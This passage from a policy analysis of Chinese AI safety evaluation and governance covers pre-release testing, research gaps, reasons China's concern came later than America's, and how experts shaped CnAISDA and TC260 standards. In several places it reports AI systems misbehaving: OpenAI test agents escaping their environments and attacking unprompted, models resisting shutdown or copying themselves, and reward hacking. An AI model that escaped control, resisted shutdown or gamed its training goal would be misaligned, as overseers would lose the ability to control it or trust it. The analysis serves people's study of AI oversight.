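Chinese evaluators differ most from the best foreign ones in their access to models before release. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before launch and has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report covered models that were already available. Outsiders have tested some Chinese models before release, including Zhipu's, but no rule requires it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has explained that China does not require developers of frontier models to run regular tests in which they attack their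 own models. The system depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

Late access matters less in one respect for open-weight models, because anyone can test the weights without permission and see how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. By then, though, it is too late to cancel the release.

None of the main Chinese testers is fully independent. Shanghai AI Lab did not include its own InternLM among the 18 models in its report. CAICT belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry, and companies sign up for its tests. Concordia AI is the closest equivalent to METR, but it wrote its open-weight framework with Zhipu. CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models itself when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025.

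Western evaluators have some of the same problems, because companies decide what to let them see. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) described external reviews of AI companies as "far from independent". Some Western companies are secretive too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI and the French company Mistral, like Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's 2026 survey.

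Chinese and foreign institutes publish too little about their computing power and staff for a direct comparison, but their tests give some clues. Shanghai AI Lab ran 18 models, some of them very large, through a dozen general tests and then the risk tests, so it is unlikely to be short of computing power for this work. It also used Inspect, free testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

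Testers may find it harder to recruit specialists than to obtain computers. AISI compares models with people who have doctorates in biology and chemistry, and with cybersecurity experts who have more than ten years' experience. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. Concordia AI relies mainly on public tests, most of them from abroad, for which others have already measured how well experts do. This is cheaper, but developers can train on public questions, which may raise their models' scores without making the models more capable.

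Chinese researchers publish unwelcome results. The Fudan team named an Alibaba model in its warning, and Concordia AI names the companies whose risk has risen. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team described reward hacking as "an inevitable consequence" of training towards an imperfect goal. CAICT, the state's tester, is more discreet. It reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often under attack, but did not name the model. Anonymous results prevent customers from avoiding such a model, although they may make companies more willing to take part in testing.

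Companies publish the fewest test results. The analysis that found so few safety reports, by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, covered 857 Chinese releases. Only nine (1.1 per cent) had published test results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, and even that count includes tests for rude language and privacy. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. It gave no figures for American companies, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller than the headline suggests.

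Officials can also change where findings are published. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Zhipu removed a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 from its website. The company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026.

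### Strong and weak areas of research

Robustness and misuse testing are the strongest parts of Chinese safety research. Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and CAICT have each used different tests to measure whether models help with cyberattacks, so one institution's mistakes are less likely to go unnoticed. The work is also practical. When the agent program OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, Chinese researchers built a tool to check its security, and CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and supplied a fix.

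This is partly because success is easy to define. A model either writes the attack code or refuses. Companies also want the results, since ordinary criminals get around safeguards with the same tricks a terrorist would use.

Interpretability research started later. In 2024 *The State of AI Safety in China* highlighted work on making models forget information, on biological and chemical misuse, and on tests for power-seeking. Interpretability, deception detection and the control of superhuman systems became active subjects in China only in 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, a summary of Concordia AI's 2025 report. Some individual work is good, such as the method for isolating dangerous knowledge that Nathan Labenz saw in Shanghai. But none of the main Chinese test programmes yet seems to use a model's internal workings to decide whether it is safe to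 release.

Research on overseeing stronger systems has a more basic difficulty, because scientists can't check answers against known solutions when a system is more capable than any person. They can do so in experiments where a weak model supervises a stronger one on problems people have already solved, which shows whether the stronger model learned what was intended. The lack of progress on loss-of-control safety in early 2026 suggests that this research has not yet made much difference to the models people use.

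Foreign companies have not solved this either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, and gave most a D or lower. The institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and may grade strictly. But this area of research is the weakest worldwide as well as in China, so Chinese laboratories can't fill the gap by copying foreign work, as they did with many of their tests for misuse.

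## Why the concern arrived later than in the United States

Americans founded an organisation to deal with superhuman AI about twenty years before anyone in China did. Yet the two governments first described AI escaping human control within a year of each other. Many explanations of China's late start account for only one of these facts.

### How long the delay was

| Milestone | United States | China | Gap |
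|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation devoted to the problem | Singularity Institute (now MIRI), 2000 | Concordia AI, about 2020 | 20 years |
| Influential book or paper | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues, 2021 | 7 years |
| Technical agenda | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | The same article, June 2021 | 5 years |
| Mass expert statement | Letter asking for a six-month pause, March 2023 | Chinese scientists signed the same letter | None |
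| Government document on loss of control | Executive order, October 2023 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Testing body | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAICT's safety benchmark, April 2024, or CnAISDA, February 2025 | 5 or 15 months |

Some of these dates are debatable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI quickly and only later became preoccupied with its dangers, so the gap may be closer to fifteen years. Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford, and it is in the American column only because of its influence in the United States. The 2021 article fills two rows because it contains both the argument and a list of countermeasures. Counting only a fuller research programme might move the Chinese date to Zhou Bowen's "causal ladder" of late 2024, which would make the gap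 more than eight years.

Huang and Zeng Yi signed the March 2023 letter alongside Americans, but an American organisation wrote it, and no Chinese group seems to have organised anything of that size. The American organisation had published a milder letter in January 2015, asking for research to keep AI beneficial. Chinese scientists were eight years late if the delay is counted from that first letter.

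CAICT is more comparable to the American institute than CnAISDA is, because CAICT tests models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes CnAISDA as more of an "engagement platform" for talking to foreigners. CAICT introduced its benchmark in April 2024, four months before the American institute signed agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### Whether officials were late at all

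Chinese officials were arguably not late. The science ministry's expert committee wrote in September 2021 that AI must always be under human control, 25 months before President Biden signed an executive order covering models that might evade such control. Sheehan cautions that the Chinese text was soft law from a single ministry and may not have represented the leadership's views. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*, the foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, days before Britain's AI Safety Summit.

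The White House discussed superintelligence as early as October 2016 but concluded that such distant worries should have little effect on current policy.

In 2025 the two governments moved in opposite directions on AI safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety. In September, TC260 added a sudden "leap" in machine intelligence to its framework as a risk. For more than a year, Chinese officials said more about runaway AI than American officials did.

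Gewirtz says Beijing at first gave the Biden administration a "cold shoulder" on AI safety, partly because it resented export controls, and agreed to discuss the subject once it saw little to lose. Biden's executive order made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. That gave it more force than the Chinese texts, but neither government noticed the danger much earlier than the other.

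The delay therefore occurred mostly outside government. For many years China had no private organisations and hardly any careers devoted to catastrophic risks from AI, and many of its engineers still sound less worried about them than American engineers do. The lack of organisations and careers may have a different cause from the engineers' calmer tone.

### Four events and what followed them

If an explanation is right, Chinese concern should have risen or fallen at particular times. Four events since 2022 make it possible to check.

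OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and concern in China grew quickly afterwards. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2023 was the first to devote a full day to safety, according to Sixth Tone, and Beijing's city government asked for benchmarks to evaluate whether AI systems were safe. Andrew Yao had been raising the subject since about 2020, but Sheehan found that he spoke about it more often and more urgently in 2023. The Party's decision on AI oversight came less than 20 months after ChatGPT's release. Western scientists were also warning about AI in 2023, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to ChatGPT and how much to their warnings.

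In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Within a month, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior leaders, warned the World Economic Forum about unrestrained competition in AI, and Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA in Paris, as Concordia AI reported. Neither was a response to R1, since Ding spoke in the week of its release and the organisers of the Paris launch must have started planning before then.

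The World AI Conference that July was a better test. The Carnegie Endowment had said beforehand that it would show how seriously leaders took frontier safety. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. People who were already worried now had a bigger platform than before. Developers changed less, and METR's comparison of safety frameworks that December still included no Chinese company.

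Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find security flaws automatically. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Beijing, which pushed domestic companies to match it. Sheehan told ChinaTalk in May that he had heard conflicting accounts of officials' mood. Some saw Mythos as another cybersecurity problem of a kind they had handled for years, while others seemed "pretty shook".

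NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports that officials next issued new guidelines on AI agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code. Some of this was probably already in preparation, because the agent guidelines came out only about a month after Mythos. Much of the alarm was also about what Americans might do with such a model, a fear that gives a government good reason to want a similar model of its own.

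The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 was different because the agents attacked without being told to. It clearly affected official writing. Zhong Yan's article on *Qiushi*'s website and version 3.0 of TC260's framework both discussed agents that break out of their test environments. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the risks have become harder for China to dismiss as a peculiarly American obsession.

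Engineers and other technology workers seem to have changed their views less, at least in public. In September many of them were still calling American warnings alarmist. Nobody appears to have surveyed the same people before and after July. Dario Amodei's essay that month also quickly shifted the discussion from the escaped agents to his motives. The incidents probably persuaded more officials than engineers, but the evidence for this comes from what people chose to publish.

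### Chinese models lagged behind

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the simplest explanation at a press conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. He said that American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, so they might perceive risks that Chinese developers could not (The Standard, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*). He thought that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, but he also wanted to balance development with managing risk. Some of this caution was lost in the New York Post's version, in which Chinese researchers "must" go faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*).

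People with a smaller commercial stake than Huawei agree with the premise. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told the Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their work is closer to the frontier. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories said they trailed the Americans by months or more and a threat to human existence seemed distant.

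Xu's argument is plausible because experience often persuades people when theory does not. An engineer who has watched her own agent break out of a sandbox knows it can happen, even if Bostrom's arguments never convinced her. If Xu is right, concern should spread as Chinese models improve, starting in the companies with the best ones. Some events in 2026 fit this prediction. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 after its hacking skills improved, and DeepSeek's engineers described their agents as "untrustworthy" in a paper submitted two days after Xu spoke. At least one Chinese company had therefore already encountered some of the risks he thought were still to come.

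Xu's explanation fails for the earlier period. Nobody had a dangerous model in 2000, when Yudkowsky and his colleagues set up their institute, or in 2014, when Bostrom published his book. Chinese models were months behind in 2026, which doesn't explain why Chinese organisations started two decades late. Yao and Huang also gave their warnings years before Chinese companies had anything like ChatGPT.

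Xu's advice is also dubious even if his premise is true. Chinese developers can read about American failures without repeating them, and a company that waits until it feels a loss of control may first feel it in an accident. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment and would gain from faster development, although Xu said the same day that the company already could not meet demand.

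### No independent money and no movement

Nick Corvino argues in ChinaTalk that the main bottleneck in China is "not ideological but material". In the United States and Britain, people who worried about superintelligence found each other online, set up non-profits and eventually attracted rich donors. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. A Chinese graduate with the same worries had no comparable place to work, and laws on charities and foreign funding made it hard to set one up.

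If this explanation is right, delays should be long where private individuals had to act first and short where the state could act alone, and the table shows this pattern. Research should also have grown quickly once state institutions took an interest, as it did after 2023.

Effective altruists also deliberately limited their outreach in China. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, a post on their online forum, recalls that a 2018 career guide called for many more people with knowledge of China but warned of the risks of building a broad-based movement there. Volunteers later supported Chinese translations of *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, both of which discuss the danger from advanced AI, but the forum post still advised against mass outreach. The movement had so few Chinese members partly because its leaders feared that a clumsy attempt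 to recruit them would do lasting harm.

Chinese politics would have made recruitment difficult anyway. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) describes how the government has crushed independent non-profits and silenced activists since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. People can complain online about fraud or lost jobs, but they have no independent groups to turn those complaints into pressure. The Party's own journals discuss runaway AI, so the subject is not forbidden, but a group formed to campaign about it would still be the kind of independent group the government suppresses.

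The ideas were available in China by 2015, when a Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* came out. Huang published his newspaper essay on building a "superbrain" the same year. A professor could read the book and write about it, but readers who were convinced had no organisation to join.

Money cannot explain the whole delay, though. The Singularity Institute was small and poor for years, and its founders had formed their views long before large donors arrived. China's laws on charities and foreign non-profits date from 2016, sixteen years after the institute was founded. They help explain why the Chinese field stayed small, but not why nobody started one in the 2000s. Saying that China had no movement doesn't explain the delay either, because it only restates it.

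### "AI risk" already meant something else

Chinese regulators of AI dealt first with what people might read or say. Sheehan describes a pattern of "control, harness, govern", which the Party had already followed with the internet. The Party first controls a technology's effect on speech, then uses the technology to improve the economy, and only later deals with the wider effects on society. Sheehan dates the control stage for AI from 2021 to 2023, when officials regulated recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI in turn. The "AI+" campaign to spread the technology through industry followed, and rules on AI companions in 2026 marked the start of the last stage.

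The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, the Party's clause on AI *anquan* followed 11 months later, and TC260 described a runaway AI two months after that. Sheehan found that extreme risks had stayed on the margins of policy debate during the first two sets of rules.

Compliance also left companies with less reason to look for other dangers. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories have many regulatory duties and so add little voluntary testing for frontier risks. American laboratories historically had few such duties and put more effort into voluntary tests. Concordia AI found that only five of the ten leading Chinese companies had reported any safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV.

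Sheehan has a more speculative explanation, which he himself called "half-baked", for why Chinese discussions give less attention to terrorists with biological weapons. He suggests that Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them, while the Party sees terrorism as mainly domestic and fears the American government more. Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both told him this was a bad theory, because the Party plans obsessively for the worst case. The theory needs better evidence than impressions of national psychology.

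The wider explanation accounts for companies and regulators better than for scientists. A computer scientist at Tsinghua could read Bostrom without the internet regulator's permission. "AI risk" also had other meanings in the United States, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, but a separate community still formed around superintelligence. The science ministry's norm on human control appeared in 2021, at the start of the control stage, so officials could consider more than one danger at once.

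### A foreign idea tied to export controls

Many Chinese researchers first hear about catastrophic risks from AI from people who also want to deny China advanced chips. Mint reports that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and that America should continue its export controls. People in Beijing could understandably treat the warning and the controls as one policy.

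ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes how bitter this has become. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a popular blog post that month that if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI, it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him. Some called Amodei's warnings alarmist, and others called his company "techno-fascist".

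Liu was worried about AI. He expected it to match his own programming skills within a year, and said he kept working only because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He feared a future in which a few companies had the best AI and everyone else had to use weaker systems. American policy had influenced which danger he took most seriously.

The order of events is a bigger problem for this explanation. Washington imposed its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT was released. If the controls had discredited the warnings, Chinese concern should have fallen or stalled after that. Instead it grew faster than ever. The 2021 article had also borrowed openly from Bostrom, apparently without his nationality counting against it. The Carnegie Endowment sees CnAISDA as evidence that foreign ideas about AI safety can become established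 in a different political system, though in a different form.

Xi has treated the danger of AI as a separate matter from American export controls on chips. In the July 2026 speech in which he asked for AI to remain under human control, he also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a veiled complaint about these controls. The export controls help explain why Chinese experts rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down, but not why China had no AI safety organisation in 2010.

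### Culture and confidence in the state

In September 2026, Lily Kuo of the New York Times reported other reasons for Chinese calm about AI risk, in an article that also appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*. One was her interviewees' confidence that the state could deal with a rogue AI by cutting the power, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible. Afra Wang, a technology journalist, pointed out that the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity or take away people's phones. She asked how anyone could convince the Party that something inside a computer was a threat.

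This explains the instinct well, but officials have partly overcome it. Xi told a meeting of Party leaders in early 2026 that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026). A blackout in one Chinese city would stop the machines there, but not a copy of the AI system running on a server in another country. Being able to cut the power is also less reassuring if nobody realizes in time that it is necessary.

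The other reason was culture. Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, cited the old idea of the "unity of heaven and humanity", which holds that people and everything they make are part of nature. On this view, AI is a companion to live with, while Westerners, who grew up with Frankenstein, expect a creation to turn on its creator. A commentary in Asia Times argues more broadly that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers saw intelligence as continuous with nature and so had no reason to treat a clever machine as a rival.

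openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* relies on recent history instead of ancient philosophy. Its author remembers watching a state television series as a child about how nine countries became great powers, with industrialisation as one of the lessons. More recent films based on Liu Cixin's novels show people surviving the threat of extinction through science and enormous feats of engineering. This version is more convincing because it identifies what today's engineers actually watched and read. A person who learned that China suffered because it lacked technology may well see a pause as the greater danger.

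Chinese philosophy can equally support alarm. Big Think points out that some of the schools people now cite to explain Chinese calm had early thinkers who often criticized machines. *What's left for us after AI?* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that giving AI human values could be "a suicidal mistake". Zeng has a similar fear about a machine that learns how people treat weaker creatures.

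Western culture is an equally poor explanation of who became worried. Germany and France also know the Frankenstein story, but neither had a prominent organisation devoted to superintelligence in 2000. Schneider even thinks that the people building AI in the West took their ideas from optimistic science fiction, such as the novels of Iain M. Banks. The early American organisers were a handful of unusual people, so we can learn little about them from the attitudes of the average American.

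Culture also changes too slowly to explain why Chinese scientists' views shifted in the first half of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. They did not stop believing in the unity of heaven and humanity in those months. Polls showing that the Chinese public is optimistic about AI do not establish a cultural explanation either, partly because censorship affects what people hear and say. Without independent evidence, it is circular to say that Chinese people worry less because their culture is less worried.

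### Whether Chinese researchers thought general AI was far off

Researchers who think AGI is centuries away have little reason to prepare for it. According to the 2021 article, mainstream academics in China did not regard AGI as a direction for research, which would explain why so few of them studied its dangers.

Concern arrived later in China even though surveys suggest that Chinese-trained researchers expected advanced AI sooner. In 2016 they expected machines to outperform people decades sooner than American-trained researchers did. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also reports that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to take over particular jobs sooner, including truck driving and surgery. By late 2023 the gap had shrunk, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers with first degrees from Asia still expected human-level AI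 11 years earlier than the rest. Many of these researchers worked outside Asia, so the surveys are only indirect evidence about researchers in Beijing.

A better version of the argument is about how AGI would arrive. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes an essay by Qian, who writes that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly as robots learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software improving itself in a sudden explosion. She suspects that each country expects the route that suits what it already has, since China has factories but is short of chips, while America has plenty of them. People who expect AGI to emerge slowly can reasonably believe that they will have time to correct mistakes, even if they also expect it soon.

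Sheehan told Thompson that Americans interpret every incident as a sign of whether AGI is close, while Chinese leaders judge new evidence without AGI in mind. Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. A Chinese official may see an escaped agent as a product fault, even if an American who already expects superintelligence will take it as confirmation that it is coming.

This difference is fading. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng told investors that DeepSeek was devoted to building AGI. Mint reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu told his staff in July that the company would work for two years on AI that can improve itself and spend billions of dollars on "extreme safety governance". Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and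 that they expect to borrow American solutions for alignment and security. If he is right, these companies could expect superintelligence soon and still do little about its dangers because they expect others to address them.

### Which explanations survive

The lack of independent institutions best explains the twenty-year gap. It accounts for why organisations appeared much later in China but government documents only a little later. This lack resulted from restrictions on civil society, difficult funding laws and a foreign movement that chose to limit its involvement in China, all of which are separate from the delay itself. Chance also mattered, because concern in the United States depended on a few people like Yudkowsky, and most countries had nobody like him. China's start looks late mainly because the United States and Britain started so early.

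The early focus on content explains a smaller delay in what regulators asked for and what companies tested. Xu's explanation applies to engineers at companies whose models had not yet surprised them, and it should apply less as the models improve. If Chinese models reach the American level and their makers still publish little about severe risks, lagging capability was never the main reason they published so little.

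Export controls explain anger at American proposals better than they explain the delay, because Chinese concern grew fastest just after Washington imposed them. The belief that AGI was far away explains even less, because the surveys contradict the claim that researchers held it, though some may still be calm because they expect AGI to come gradually. Culture is the weakest of the six explanations. Fear of falling behind may make Chinese engineers reluctant to slow down, but general claims about Chinese thought mostly restate the difference between the two countries without explaining it.

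## How expert opinion reaches Chinese policy

Chinese experts who worry about AI have few independent organisations that can lobby the government, so most work through official institutions. They sit on committees, brief leaders, write reports, draft standards and propose laws. Officials decide whether to use their ideas, and often drop them without explanation.

### Committees, lectures, reports and draft laws

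Ministries can seek advice by appointing committees of scholars. The science ministry's committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chaired and which includes Zeng Yi, published the 2021 norms on human control. Singer and colleagues consider these norms the first significant appearance of the scientists' concern in policy. But the norms were not binding, and officials writing binding rules at the time still focused on content.

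At a Politburo study session, a specialist lectures to the Party's top officials, Xi speaks, and state media publish a summary. The April 2025 session was the first on AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China, and Zheng Nanning gave the lecture. The summary included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In its account of the World AI Conference that July, Concordia AI reported Zheng's warning that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement.

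Outsiders don't know whether Zheng told the Politburo the same thing in April. Even if he did, leaders may have invited him because they were already interested in his subject, so the invitation alone does not prove that he changed their minds.

Think tanks and universities have more regular contact with officials. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels for policy ideas in China, and note that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research in line with national goals. CAICT can send a report directly to the industry ministry. A think tank can also keep an idea from going further. CAICT ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-low priority in 2025, which gave officials a credible reason to deal with data leaks first.

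Legal scholars became involved after the government announced plans for an AI law in June 2023. One group is based at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and another is centred on the China University of Political Science and Law. The CASS model law would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In 2025 one expert draft law added protection for whistleblowers, which could be useful in an industry whose employees rarely discuss its dangers in public.

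Both groups gave more attention to extreme risks in early 2026. The CASS group's outline for the next version of its draft proposed that developers monitor their models and prevent catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. The other group called for standards on frontier safety and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that this second group had invited several of the CASS drafters as guest experts, so the groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected.

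The legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500, it has published no official draft. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the expert drafts, denies that the effort has stalled. According to AI Safety in China, she argues that lawmakers can add AI provisions to other laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law, as they revise them. This could work well for errors made by self-driving cars, but a model that copies itself between servers does not belong to any single industry, so it would still need a separate rule.

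### How a group of experts built CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the best example of Chinese experts getting an institution they wanted. Its main supporters had useful connections. Xi has praised Andrew Yao's scientific work in a public letter, and Xue advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs a centre at Tsinghua that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng had served on a UN advisory body.

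Chinese experts could point to foreign summits when arguing at home for an AI safety institute. At Bletchley in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced their institutes in front of a Chinese delegation of academics led by a vice minister of science. A year later, American officials held the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although a few Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina suggests that this was at least partly because China had no such institute.

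Experts could therefore tell officials that China needed an institute to be properly represented. Officials were probably easier to persuade of this than of the need for new restrictions on Chinese companies, because the government already wanted a larger role in setting global rules for AI.

The idea of an institute became public at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024. Max Tegmark, a researcher based in the United States, raised it, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. The Party's decision on AI oversight the next month did not mention an institute, but some people took it as a sign that leaders might support one.

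Several groups then competed for the role. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. A Shanghai institute followed in July and a Beijing one, which Zeng leads, in September. That month Zeng also showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations. Websites for a purported national institute appeared, although the government had not announced one.

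The eventual solution was a coalition, which saved the government from having to choose a winner. CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The hosts were Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. CnAISDA has eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
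- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
- Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry.

Neither of the new municipal institutes is on the list. Zeng still became one of CnAISDA's named experts, since he is also a professor at the Institute of Automation. CCID is the surprising member because it has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development among the many safety specialists.

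The British institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and has employed more than 100 full-time staff. When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA in June 2025, it appeared to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own. An organisation without these can represent China at a conference but cannot inspect a model at a company such as Alibaba. CnAISDA used an address and telephone number at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

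It is also unclear which part of the government supports CnAISDA. Fu said only that it had government support, which an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed, according to AI Frontiers. The commission has become more involved in AI, which the CAC and the industry and science ministries also handle. If the commission is the main sponsor, the experts won over an agency responsible for economic growth rather than the main AI regulator.

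Such divisions can limit what a leader's approval achieves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in talks between China and the United States, approval from the top creates "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can test models, set thresholds and coordinate economic and security interests. The phrase also fairly describes CnAISDA in its first year.

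CnAISDA's most visible work came at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Besides the plenary session on safety, it held panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed subjects such as technical verification (ways to check that others are keeping an agreement). It also reissued the Chinese industry's safety commitments of December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed the original commitments but was absent from the new version, and CnAISDA had no power to make companies sign again.

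CnAISDA may since have lost some of its diplomatic role. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai. That September, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. There is modest support for this prediction in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, published a year later, where the principle on international cooperation names the new organisation as an authoritative platform and does not mention CnAISDA. There also seems to be little public record of CnAISDA's work after the 2025 conference.

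The project may still have made its members more influential. Singer and colleagues expected its real effect to come through this influence, and thought Xi's speech at the April 2025 study session might be an early sign of it. But the speech came only two months after the Paris launch, and Zheng, who gave the session's lecture, is not among the people they name as CnAISDA's builders.

### The standards route

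Standards committees give experts less publicity than CnAISDA did but bring them closer to rules that companies must follow. Scholars, testers and company engineers write the AI Safety Governance Framework together, under the CAC's guidance. The lead drafters have changed between editions. China's computer emergency response centre, which is under the CAC, organised the work on version 2.0. Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre as the lead drafters of version 3.0.

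The acknowledgements in version 2.0 list leading laboratories and universities as well as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer. OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations contributed to version 3.0. With so many contributors, outsiders cannot tell who proposed a particular sentence. The passage on models that resist shutdown, for example, may have come from a scientist or from an official who had read about such a model in the news.

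Ideas most often disappear between the framework and the standards that follow it. Version 1.0 described an AI that copies itself and seeks power, but AI Safety in China found that the framework's technical measures were mostly not aimed at such dangers. Progress can also be slow. TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks ten days after publishing version 2.0 in September 2025, but grading AI applications was still on its list of priorities the following April.

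TC260 set up WG9, a working group dedicated to AI safety, on 20 March 2026. The previous group had also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing. At WG9's first meeting on 31 March, its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for work on frontier risks and asked members to explore ways for countries to recognise one another's test results. Such recognition could save companies from repeating tests in every market, so it may appeal to officials who don't share his worries about the technology.

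Four days later TC260 published six priorities for the year:

1. grading the security of AI applications;
2. assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
3. AI companions and other humanlike services;
4. the safety of agents;
5. safety guardrails;
6. data security and personal information.

The fourth and fifth could help keep a system under control. None of the six is specifically about self-replication, deception or weapons. The list is probably weak evidence about Zhou's influence, since TC260 must have prepared most of it before he became chair.

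WG9's output is hard to identify. According to AI Safety in China, the first standard from TC260's spring report on agents would probably be a basic security framework. Both that standard and the mandatory standard for agents fall within WG9's field, but there is no published information on how much of the work its members did. WG9 was also supposed to propose a new overall plan for AI safety standards, because the existing one dates from January 2025 and implements only version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The new plan would be the best evidence of what Zhou and his colleagues want companies to do.

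### Whether experts cause policy or follow it

The main evidence that scientists influence policy is that officials later use similar language. The dates support this only in part.

| Date | What experts or AI systems did | What officials wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues warned of self-improving AI | Science ministry norms required human control |
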